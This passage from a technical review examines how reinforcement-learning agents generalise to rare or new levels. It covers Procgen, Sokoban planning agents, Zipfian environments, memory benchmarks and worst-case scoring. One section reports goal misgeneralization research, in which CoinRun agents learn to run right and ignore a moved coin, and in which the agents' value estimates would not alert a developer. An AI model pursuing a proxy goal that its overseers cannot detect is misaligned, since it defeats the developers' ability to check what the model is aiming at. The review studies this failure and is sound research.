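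The final score can also hide failures on the hardest levels, because it averages over all of them. CoinRun's generator chooses one of three difficulty settings at random for each level. An agent that solves 80% of new levels overall could be solving 80% at each setting, or every level at the two easier settings and about 40% at the hardest.

### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, to find out whether the same pattern holds more widely. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels.

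In many of the games, training scores rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score, because the network has more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the easy levels in a large set, where the agent learns skills it needs on the hard ones.

The researchers also ran an experiment that imitates older video-game benchmarks. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only after completing a level. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels and appeared to make steady progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

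For a full comparison they recommend 500 training levels per game, and for a cheaper one 200 levels at an easier setting. To combine the games into one number, they rescale each game's average return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained with its view blanked out. In CoinRun it is 5 out of 10, so even an agent that sees nothing collects the coin about half the time. An agent that collects it in 80% of levels has a return of 8 and a rescaled score of only 0.6.

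The headline figure is the mean of these scores over the 16 games, so it averages over levels and then over games. Cobbe and colleagues chose the mean because they saw no need to be robust to outliers. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it hides whether failures are concentrated. The raw results would not be easy to use for a tail score either, because the designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game can be solved, and an agent's worst 1% might be the ones that can't.

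Later papers often test on far fewer episodes than the CoinRun study. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the protocol that requires less compute and averages results over 100 evaluation episodes. A sample that small can easily miss a rare kind of level.

Methods such as LEEP and ExpGen have since raised scores on some Procgen games, but the benchmark remains difficult for ordinary agents, as Keshari's 2026 results on heist showed. Procgen's standard games need little memory, so results on them are much better evidence about the effects of limited training data than about the effects of hidden information.

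### Observational overfitting

An agent can overfit even when every level has the same underlying task. Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for cases where the agent relies on features of the observation that correlate with reward in training but don't affect how the task works. Their example is the Sonic agent that followed the scoreboard.

The scoreboard explained only a small part of that agent's drop in return on new levels. The agent trained on 47 levels until its return reached about 5,000. On 11 new levels, the deeper of two networks averaged 1,130, or 1,250 if the researchers covered the scoreboard during training. The training and test figures are not strictly comparable, because test episodes began from various points in the levels, but most of the drop clearly remained with the scoreboard covered. The researchers also found that the agent responded to clouds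 and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

To study the effect in isolation, they built tasks in which the rules never change and only the appearance does. The agent's observation in level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $f$ produces features that mean the same thing in every level, $g_\theta$ produces features whose meaning depends on the level, and $h$ combines both sets of features. In Sonic, $f$ would produce the character and the enemies, and $g_\theta$ would produce the clouds.

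Song and colleagues' simplest case is a control problem with linear equations, where both sets of features, $f$ and $g_\theta$, contain the whole state. In a single training level, the agent can compute the best action from $f$ alone, from $g_\theta$ alone, or from any mixture with weight $\alpha$ on $f$ and $1-\alpha$ on $g_\theta$. All of these mixtures get the same training score, but only $\alpha = 1$ is right in every new level. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the agent's control signal would come from features it misreads. They prove for a one-step version that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot remove the unwanted part that comes from $g_\theta$.

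In the experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though they do not let the policy compute anything new. This may be part of why larger networks do better on CoinRun and Procgen.

### Sokoban, where the agent sees everything

Sokoban is a useful comparison because it requires long plans, but the agent sees the entire board. The agent must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. If an agent fails on a new level, it has either misread the board or planned badly.

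Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, released a large collection of such levels, known as Boxoban, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. They divided levels into training and test sets, with 900,000 unfiltered levels in their largest training set. The collection comes in three difficulties:

- Unfiltered levels come straight from the generator.
- Medium levels are newly generated ones that a fairly weak agent failed to solve in ten attempts.
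- Hard levels are what remained after filtering again with a stronger agent.

The weak agent solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, so at most about 5% of the generator's levels can qualify as medium. The researchers collected enough of these rare, difficult levels to train and test on.

The DRC agent has a stack of memory layers that it runs several times before each move. It learns from reward alone, with no built-in search. A version with three layers and three repeats solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, but that average can hide failures on rare levels. If medium levels made up 5% of the total and accounted for all the failures, the agent would solve only 80% of them.

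Guez and colleagues tested agents on the tail separately, but those agents had trained on it. After training on medium levels, the three-layer agent solved 91.5% of them and a nine-layer agent solved 94%. The nine-layer agent solved 80% of the hard levels. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% of them, but took 10 hours, compared with under 48 minutes for the agent. The search solved more hard levels from the same information, so at least some of the agent's failures on them came from its planning.

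The size of the training set mattered here too. With 10,000 unfiltered levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 points for the three-layer agent and 33.5 for a smaller version with one layer and no repeats. When levels had seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the larger agent's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller agent's by 18.5%.

Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solved about 5% more medium levels when made to wait a few steps before moving, which gave them time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) breaks such an improvement down by level. Six extra steps raised the agent's overall success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels but failed another 2.2% that it had solved without the extra steps.

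The same paper describes a level on which the agent's planning fails. Two boxes must go on different targets, but the agent tries to put both on the same one. It pushes one box onto the target, moves it off to make room for the other, and keeps swapping them. The agent can see the whole board, so a hidden wall or box cannot explain this loop.

More recent work has looked inside these networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an agent trained on levels with four boxes forms internal plans that connect boxes to targets, and that it also does this on levels with five or six. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reconstructs how one DRC network extends its plans and reports that the findings hold in four other networks. It still describes DRC as the state of the art among Sokoban agents that learn without a model of the game.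 Both papers make it more credible that these agents plan and that their failures can be planning failures, though neither gives a new failure rate for rare levels.

### Moving the coin

A low score on new levels can mean that an agent has lost its skill or that it is skilfully doing the wrong thing. To tell these apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed one feature of CoinRun. They trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable place.

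The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They count it as a capability failure if an agent instead dies or gets stuck. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same reward, so nothing had taught the agents to prefer one to the other.

They also let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level to test what it had learned. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so monitoring the critic would not have warned a developer that the agent was about to miss the coin.

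For a small grid world, researchers calculated whether a recorded path was more probable if the agent was heading for some square or following an arbitrary rule. An agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour instead.

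An agent running right will often touch the coin by accident, so the success rate alone can look like a partly successful search for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a separate study of the same problem, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.1% of the moved coins, while a baseline for collecting the coin in passing reached 55.5%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's better survival.

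A validation set with every coin at the right-hand end would never reveal this failure, however many levels it had, because the test levels come from a different distribution.

Fairly small changes to the training levels helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

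The 2% result is surprising because ignoring the coin loses so little reward. If an agent that ignores the coin misses about 45% of the moved ones, its training success falls by only 0.9 percentage points. One likely reason 2% was enough is that the same behavior, going to the coin, works on both the altered and the ordinary levels. Rare cases that each require a different behavior are harder to learn.

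### Zipf's law

Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three environments full of such cases. The name comes from Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a language. The most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, followed by a very long tail of rare words. In general form, the probability of the item with rank $x$ is

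$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a larger $\alpha$ makes the distribution more uneven.

Zipf's Playroom skews how often each object comes up. The agent is in a 3D room with three objects, out of 50 in total, and has to lift the one named in an instruction or put it in the right box. The skew is $\alpha = 3$ for lifting and $\alpha = 2$ for putting. Zipf's Labyrinth skews how often the agent trains on each of 30 different 3D tasks, with $\alpha = 1$.

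In Zipf's Gridworld, the agent has to find a particular object in a nine-room map that it can only partly see. The 20 maps appear with Zipfian frequencies ($\alpha = 2$), and the 20 objects in each map become the target with similarly uneven frequencies. The start and the objects stay in the same places within each map, so an agent could succeed by memorising a route to every object. The test uses tasks that the training environment also includes but rarely presents.

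How rare is easy to work out. The four least common maps make up 0.74% of episodes. If the targets also have $\alpha = 2$, the four least common objects on those maps come up in

$$0.0074 \times 0.0074 \approx 0.0055\%$$

of episodes, or one in 18,000. An agent that failed all of them would lose less than 0.01 points from its average on the training distribution. A validation set of 1,000 episodes from that distribution would have a 95% chance of containing none.

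Chan and colleagues therefore also score each agent on all cases weighted equally, and on only the rarest 20% of cases, again weighted equally. In Gridworld, the rare score covers the four rarest objects on the four rarest maps. The table shows results for IMPALA, a widely used training algorithm, with a standard memory network (an LSTM). Labyrinth scores are relative to human performance, and the others are success rates.

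| Environment | Training distribution | All cases equally | Rarest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.97 or higher | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 0.97 or higher | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Labyrinth, order reversed | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The result is clearest in Gridworld, where the success rate is 85% on the training distribution and 24% on the rarest cases. In the Playroom, an agent that looks nearly perfect in training lifts the wrong object, or none, in about 40% of rare cases. Picking one of the three objects at random would fail two-thirds of the time.

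The Labyrinth results are harder to interpret because agents scored no worse on the six rarest tasks, which still make up 5.5% of training, than on all tasks weighted equally. Some tasks may also be easier than others. Reversing the task frequencies, so that the rare tasks became the common ones, helps separate rarity from difficulty. Scores on the training distribution stayed well above the equal-weight average under both orderings, which suggests that practice matters as well as difficulty.

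An average over all cases can favour the agent that is worse on rare ones. In Gridworld, an agent with no memory scored 0.77 when all cases were weighted equally, compared with 0.69 for an agent with an LSTM. On the rarest cases, the agent without memory scored 0.13 and the LSTM agent scored 0.24. A developer who looked only at the average would have picked the agent without memory. These scores are medians of only three runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

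Several standard techniques helped a little. With prioritised replay, the agent trains more often on past experiences it had predicted poorly. Removing this lowered a different algorithm's success on rare putting tasks from 0.44 to 0.36. Training IMPALA to reconstruct its images and instructions from memory raised its success on rare items from 0.59 to 0.66 in lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 in putting. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, did not reliably help.

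The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues trained an agent and an ordinary image classifier to tell which of two objects an instruction named. Both were always right on the training distribution, but on rare objects the agent was right 66% of the time and the classifier 64%. The researchers had expected the classifier to do better, because an agent also skews its own data by choosing where to go. The agent may have made up for this by seeing each object from many angles.

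### An episodic memory for rare cases

Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, give the agent a store of past experiences and reserve it for rare ones. An LSTM carries information through a single episode. Their episodic memory keeps experiences from earlier episodes, so that the agent can use them when a similar situation returns. Nobody tells the agent which situations are rare, so the method has to find them:

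1. Keep recent images in a buffer, together with the state of the agent's LSTM at the time.
2. Train the network to recognise each image after adding noise and blacking out part of it, and to tell it apart from the other images. The error on this exercise is the contrastive loss.
3. Track a moving average of each image's loss. The network learns common images quickly, so an image whose loss stays high is probably rare.
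4. At regular intervals, copy the images with the highest averages into the episodic memory.
5. When acting, find the $K$ stored experiences most similar to the present one, average their LSTM states, and feed the result to the agent's LSTM.

The moving average in step 3 is the "momentum" of the title:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the latest loss and $\beta = 0.97$. Using only the latest loss worked less well. In step 5, closer matches count for more, since each weight is roughly one divided by the squared distance between the stored experience and the current one.

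The method was tested on smaller versions of Gridworld and Labyrinth and on a new environment, Zipf's 3DWorld, which has seven maps of five objects each. Each table cell gives the success rates, in percent, on the training distribution, on all cases weighted equally, and on the rare cases.

| Agent | Gridworld | 3DWorld | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 88.3 / 41.1 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 65.6 / 33.3 | 63.3 / 27.9 / 5.0 |
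| With plain episodic memory | 92.9 / 51.2 / 25.0 | 97.3 / 74.3 / 42.6 | 68.5 / 45.3 / 23.1 |
| With the full method | 98.5 / 66.3 / 25.2 | 99.2 / 80.1 / 55.6 | 71.3 / 54.2 / 32.2 |

The full method scored highest in every column. It beat plain episodic memory by 13 points on the rare cases in 3DWorld and by 9 points on those in Labyrinth. In Gridworld, choosing rare experiences for the memory helped on moderately rare combinations but added almost nothing on the rarest cases, where plain memory already scored 25%.

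The rare scores are based on very few cases. This Gridworld has ten maps with ten objects each, so the rarest fifth of maps and the rarest fifth of objects form only four combinations. Because everything on a map stays in place, an agent tends to learn a combination completely or not at all, so a score of 25% probably means that it learned one of the four. Labyrinth had six tasks instead of the original 30, so its rare score depends on one or two tasks.

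Fernandes and colleagues used smaller environments because they could not reproduce the original results at full size with their own version of IMPALA and limited computing power. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Chan and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the smaller Gridworld may even be harder, given the shorter training. Each result is a median of three runs.

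Performance on the rare cases also depended heavily on the settings. In Gridworld tests of different values, the rare score was always close to 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, as expected with four combinations. Copying experiences into memory every 8 rounds of training gave 99.9% on the training distribution, 84.4% with all cases weighted equally and 49.8% on the rare cases. Copying every 32 rounds gave 99.1%, 76.9% and 74.8%. These figures come without any measure of variation between runs, and the difference on rare cases is a single combination. If that difference is real, a developer who chose the setting by either of the first two scores would have picked 8 rounds, which fails more often on rare cases.

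## Experiments that change what the agent can see

An agent with a restricted view may score badly because it lacks information, or because of a problem that would also hurt it with a full view. For example, its network may be too small, its memory may make training harder, or its learning rule may settle on a poor policy, as in Gözel's steering task. A low score alone is not enough to tell which of these is the cause.

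A high score can mislead in the same way. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated robots and hid some of the robots' readings. On two of the robots, agents that had memory but saw only positions scored higher than memoryless agents that saw every reading. Extra information cannot explain the higher scores, because the agents with memory saw fewer readings.

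Researchers can measure the effect of hidden information by running the same agent on two versions of a task that differ only in what the agent can see. To explain a validation-to-test gap, they would have to run both versions on both sets of levels. Suppose the agent solves 90% of validation levels and 75% of test levels with a partial view, and 95% and 90% with the full view. Hiding information then lowers the success rate by 5 points in validation and 15 in the test, so it accounts for 10 points of the 15-point drop seen with the partial view.

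None of the experiments below goes that far. Most report only averages, so we can't tell whether hiding information made every level slightly harder or a few levels impossible.

### Twin games

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ten small video games, each with a fully observed and a partially observed version. The two versions have the same rules, rewards, actions and image format. In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The full version shows every past hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. An agent that remembered everything could rebuild the full display, so the best possible score is the same in both.

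Wang and colleagues compare three scores: with memory and a partial view, with memory and a full view, and with a full view but no memory. Two differences follow:

$$\text{observability gap} = J_{\text{full}}^{\text{memory}} - J_{\text{partial}}^{\text{memory}}, \qquad \text{memory bias} = J_{\text{full}}^{\text{memory}} - J_{\text{full}}^{\text{no memory}}.$$

The observability gap is the loss from having to infer the state. The memory bias is the effect of adding a memory when the agent doesn't need one. Rearranging gives

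$$J_{\text{partial}}^{\text{memory}} = J_{\text{full}}^{\text{no memory}} + \text{memory bias} - \text{observability gap}.$$

The paper's results for individual games show that similar-looking failures can arise in very different ways. The LRU in the table is a fast kind of recurrent network.

| Agent and game | Full view, no memory | Full view, memory | Partial view, memory | Memory bias | Observability gap |
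|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRU, Navigator (easy) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.44 | +0.03 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, Battleship (easy) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 0.07 |
| LRU, Tetris (easy) | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| LRU, Battleship (hard) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

In Navigator, a route-finding game, hiding the map explains the low score. The transformer's poor result in Battleship is mostly a memory bias, since it did almost as badly when everything was visible. In Tetris, the agent with memory failed equally in the fully and partially observable versions, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that its memory worked. In the last row, oddly, the LRU scored higher with less information. Hiding information also changes the images an agent learns from, so the observability gap doesn't measure only the effect of missing information.

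Differences in observability gap and memory bias can cancel out. With the partial view, the recurrent designs Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU averaged 0.469 and 0.471 over all the games. Gated DeltaNet's observability gap was 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's, but its memory bias was 0.091 worse. The two memories would therefore seem equally good to anyone comparing only the final scores.

In Battleship and MineSweeper, a larger memory state tended to narrow the observability gap, while stacking more memory layers eventually worsened the memory bias. These results suggest that a developer whose agent fails in both versions should try a smaller memory first, and one whose agent fails only with the partial view should try a larger one.

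These results are mean returns, and the main ones are averaged over five training runs. The games start from random positions, but Wang and colleagues do not separate training levels from test levels or score rare levels.

### Value smearing

With a full view, the current picture contains everything an agent needs to estimate its future reward. Wang and colleagues tested whether trained agents used only that picture. For each past picture $o_t$ in an episode, they calculated how much a small change to its pixels would alter the agent's action values $Q$ at the end, then divided by the total over all pictures:

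$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \left\lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \right\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \left\lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a) \right\rVert_1}.$$

Here $n$ is the last step considered, so ideally $\delta(n)$ would be 1 and no earlier picture would count. The paper calls the average of $\delta$ over many episodes the recall density.

Pictures from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial influence in every game and with every kind of memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. The agents could have ignored their memory, because they had a direct connection from the current picture to the policy, but they did not. Smearing also appeared under three training algorithms and in a test on the pole-balancing game CartPole where the agent had to predict only its immediate reward.

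One likely reason is that old pictures correlate with future reward as long as the agent behaves as it did in training. The Sonic agent relied on its scoreboard in much the same way. This reliance does little harm on familiar episodes but may mislead the agent when an episode begins differently.

Wang and colleagues altered past observations in recorded episodes in two ways. In one test, they added noise to a single image. In the other, they shuffled the first few images, so that each image was familiar but their order was not. The second test matters because noise might disrupt only the part of the network that processes images, whereas a change caused by shuffling has to come from the memory.

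Both alterations changed the agents' later action values, and sometimes their preferred action. In CartPole, one noisy picture could change the chosen action 50 and even 100 steps later. A transformer showed the same weakness in the shuffling test. It has no recurrent state to corrupt, but it can still attend to the old pictures.

Rare faults can affect many more decisions when their effects last. If one picture in a thousand is corrupted, a memoryless agent makes 0.1% of its decisions from a corrupted picture. For an agent with memory, if each corrupted picture can influence the next 100 decisions, about 9.5% of decisions could be affected.

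This could plausibly explain how one unfamiliar observation leads to a long run of bad decisions, and a validation set without such observations would miss the problem. But the experiment doesn't show that agents fail this way. The plots show selected examples of changed preferences, not how often the agent's actions change or how much return it loses. A different action may also be just as good. Wang and colleagues present smearing as only one possible cause of the memory bias.

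### Tasks that memory can improve

Before testing a new kind of memory, researchers need to know whether memory could help with the task. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" if an agent with more information about the state scores clearly higher than one with less, other things being roughly equal. Their benchmark, POBAX, uses the less-informed agent's score as a floor and the better-informed agent's score as a ceiling. If a memory agent scores between them, it has probably recovered some of the missing information.

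The performance ceiling must be one that an agent with memory could reach. In the POBAX version of Battleship, the agent observes only whether its latest shot hit. An agent that could see the ships would never miss, and an agent relying on memory could not match that. Tao and colleagues therefore use the average score of an ideal player who knows the results of all past shots. In a survival game where they hide the player's inventory, their ceiling is the score of a transformer agent that can see the inventory.

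They distinguish eight common forms of partial observability:

| What is hidden | Example | In POBAX? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact readings, because of noise | A pole-balancing task with noisy sensors | no |
| Things behind other objects or out of range | A robot seen from one camera | yes |
| The state of particular objects | Rocks whose value the agent has to test | yes |
| The agent's own location | A maze seen a few squares at a time | yes |
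| Positions or velocities | A walking robot that senses only velocity | yes |
| Other players' strategies | Games with several agents | no |
| What changed since the last episode | A maze with a new start and goal | yes |
| One long random sequence | Repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards | no |

POBAX leaves out other players because separate benchmarks cover them, and it leaves out the card task because that task tests only the length of memory. It lists noise as a form of partial observability but doesn't include it in the benchmark, since memoryless agents often handle it well.

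Tao and colleagues tested three memory methods: PPO with a recurrent network, a variant with an extra training objective designed for partial observability, and PPO with a transformer. They report that all three scored above the memoryless agent and below the better-informed one across the benchmark. The results are means over 30 training runs with 95% confidence intervals, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to explain them.

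Memory improvability depends on the training setup as well as the task. In one maze, agents generally learned better when they trained on 256 copies of the maze at once instead of 64, with the same total number of steps. Wider networks also helped on a walking task, though each increase in width helped less. POBAX fixes settings like these for each task, and its two mazes need 256 and 512 copies before agents learn effectively. POBAX leaves out a third maze because agents could not learn it. That maze is also hard to explore, so failure there would not have been good evidence of poor memory.

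The mazes' starts and goals vary between episodes, but POBAX's main results include no held-out levels and no separate score for rare ones. A researcher can use POBAX to check whether a memory helps on average, but would need another test to find where it fails.

### Replacing stale information

Most memory tests measure whether an agent can retain a fact. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also replace one. In its Endless T-Maze, the agent walks down a series of corridors. At the start of each, it briefly sees a cue that indicates whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue cancels the last, so an agent that keeps following the first cue will soon take a wrong turn.

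They compared four kinds of memory, each of which handles old information differently:

- An LSTM has a forget gate, a learned control that decides at each step how much of every stored value to keep.
- GTrXL is a transformer that looks back over stored states from earlier steps.
- FFM stores traces that fade exponentially with time.
- SHM keeps a matrix of stored values and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken.

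The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents completed every corridor. Each agent was tested in the same setting it trained in, where corridors had either one fixed length or random lengths up to a maximum.

| Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10, fixed length 5 | 100 | 61 | 23 | 100 | 0 |
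| 10, fixed length 10 | 83 | 2 | 2 | 73 | 0 |
| 1, random length up to 5 | 100 | 47 | 55 | 92 | 26 |
| 3, random length up to 5 | 100 | 15 | 4 | 43 | 1 |
| 10, random length up to 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, random length up to 10 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The LSTM was the only agent that reliably replaced old cues when corridor lengths varied. FFM did well with fixed lengths, where the current cue is always the same age when the agent reaches the junction, so letting memories fade at a fixed rate may be enough. With random lengths, the agent has to discard the old cue when the new one arrives, however recent the old one is.

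Agents that score near zero can still complete most of a task. In mazes with three or five corridors, GTrXL and SHM typically completed all but one. Some of that may have been trial and error, but whole-episode success is a strict measure of a single skill because one failed corridor fails the episode.

Shchendrigin and colleagues also tested agents on numbers and lengths of corridor not used in training. LSTM agents trained on several corridors of random length handled shorter corridors and different numbers of them, and had some success when the maximum length doubled from 5 to 10. FFM handled more or fewer corridors only when it had trained on fixed lengths. In a further comparison, the LSTM, which has three gates, handled new lengths best, followed by a GRU with two gates and then a plain recurrent network with none.

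This supports the idea that learned forgetting helps, but the main comparison is seriously confounded because the agents ran on different software with different training settings. All trained for 2 million steps, but the listed batch sizes imply about 39,000 network updates for the LSTM and only about 1,500 for SHM and FFM. The researchers tuned each agent separately, which may justify some of the difference. Still, a version of the task in which the cue stays visible would help show whether the weaker agents lacked memory or training.

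There is also a problem with the error bars, which the paper describes as standard errors over ten training runs. With five fixed corridors of length 10, the LSTM's success rate is 0.69 ± 0.31, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard error above about 0.15. The result would fit three runs, two with 100% success and one with 7%. In that case, none of the trained agents had a success rate close to the mean.

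In a second task, Color-Cubes, the agent has to fetch cubes of given colours on a small grid but sees the colours only at certain moments. With one cube, the LSTM succeeded in 52% of episodes and the other three memory agents succeeded in all of them. With three cubes that sometimes teleport, every agent scored zero. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that these memories cannot keep several changing facts up to date. Without results from a fully observed version of the task, poor exploration or too little training could explain the zeros equally well.

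All the scores are average success rates over 100 episodes per trained agent. An agent that succeeds in all 100 could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The tests with new corridor lengths change every level between training and testing, so they test a general shift rather than rare cases.

### When sensors fail

In games with a partial view, the same information is usually missing throughout. A robot's sensors may instead drop out and recover. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) models this with two layers of random failure. Each sensor can fail by itself, and each group of sensors can fail together, as when several share a power line. A reading gets through only when both the sensor and its group are working.

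If a component fails with probability $p_f$ per step and recovers with probability $p_r$, it works for a share $p_r/(p_f+p_r)$ of the time. The experiments used 1% and 90% for individual sensors, and 55% and 90% for groups. A sensor therefore works

$$\frac{0.9}{0.91} \times \frac{0.9}{1.45} \approx 61\%$$

of the time.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on how much such failures can cost. Let $S$ be the total discounted loss from choosing actions with some readings missing. Its average satisfies

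$$\mathbb{E}[S] \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-u_i)\,h_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the share of time that sensor $i$ works and $h_i$ the average size of its readings. $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to a changed reading, and $L_Q$ how sharply future return depends on the action. A policy that reacts smoothly has a smaller bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in a single episode also satisfies

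$$S \le \mathbb{E}[S] + C\min\left(A,\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right), \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{2k\tau}{1-\gamma^2}} + \frac{4k\tau}{3}.$$

Here $k = \ln(2/\delta)$, $C$ is the largest possible loss at one step, and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly how many steps it takes for the present condition of the robot and its sensors to stop affecting their later condition.

The bound on mean loss depends only on how often each sensor works, while long outages raise $\tau$ and loosen the bound on individual episodes. Two robots with the same average uptime could therefore have the same bound on mean loss but very different bounds on their bad episodes. This is a reason to examine the tail, though a looser bound does not prove it is worse.

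For realistic settings, the second bound quickly becomes uninformative as $\tau$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the added term is about $24C$ when $\tau = 1$. By $\tau = 9$ it reaches its cap of $100C$, which is the loss if every step went as badly as possible. The proof also assumes that the policy acts only on the current readings, so it does not apply to the agents with memory in the experiments.

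Those experiments used four simulated robots and compared a memoryless agent with recurrent networks, state-space models (a related family of sequence models) and transformers. Each type trained with PPO for a million steps in each of eight runs. When every sensor worked, the memoryless agent often did best, as expected when the current readings are sufficient. When sensors failed, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues report, transformer agents kept substantially more of their return than the other types.

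That ranking reverses the one in the Endless T-Maze, where the LSTM beat the transformer. The tasks place different demands on memory, because a robot can often estimate a missing reading from the last few steps and, unlike the maze agent, has no old instruction to discard. Neither study supports a general ranking of memory architectures.

The experiment's failures are called "persistent", but they were much shorter than that word implies. If the failure model advances once per simulation step, as its equations imply, a failed group has a 90% chance of recovering at the next step. The average outage then lasts 1.1 steps, and only 1% last three steps or longer. If groups instead failed independently at each step, for the same share of the time, about 14% of outages would last that long. The experiment is therefore a good test of flickering sensors, but it included few long outages.

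The agents also received an extra input marking which readings were missing, an advantage that real robots may lack. The final scores are medians with confidence intervals, based on 100 test episodes, and do not show how agents performed during the longest outages. The setup does not make any kind of failure rarer in training than in testing.

### New tasks with a partial view

Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning comes closer to testing hidden information and new tasks together. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, then receives a new reward function and has to act on it without further training. Hidden information can make the agent misjudge both its current state and its task.

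Jeen and colleagues found in 2025 that standard zero-shot methods perform worse when the state is only partly observable, and that adding memory helps. They also tested agents in environments where the dynamics, the rules that determine what actions do, changed without the agents being informed. The 2025 work on behavioural foundation models described earlier also deals with such hidden changes.

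In both cases the test conditions differ from those in training, which is not true of most of the experiments with paired views. But the main comparisons use aggregate scores, which do not show how each agent did on its worst levels.

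## Benchmarks that score an agent's worst levels

Nobody knows in advance which levels an agent will do worst on, so a tester has to run it on a great many and see. Rutherford and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels in which a path to the goal exists.
2. Run the finished agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Rank the levels by success rate and select the worst 1%, 5% or any other share.
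4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

The result is CVaR over levels, and repeating the last two steps for different shares gives a curve. Researchers had usually tested such agents on hand-designed mazes, a choice that Rutherford and colleagues criticize as arbitrary.

The first step keeps impossible levels from filling the worst 1%. A larger test can detect rarer weaknesses. Suppose a test has 10,000 levels and an agent fails completely on a kind of maze that makes up one level in 1,000. About ten of its worst 100 levels will be these mazes, which takes about 10 points off its score on the worst 1% but only 0.1 points off its mean. If the maze makes up one level in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the test doesn't include it.

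### Why the scoring needs new episodes

Agent B, which was equally good at every maze, looked weaker when the same episodes both ranked and scored its levels. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, give an example in which the agent has a true success rate of 50% on every level and the tester runs four episodes on each. By chance, the agent fails all four episodes on 1/16 of the levels and succeeds exactly once on 4/16. The worst quarter therefore consists of every level with no successes, plus enough levels with one success to make up the other 3/16:

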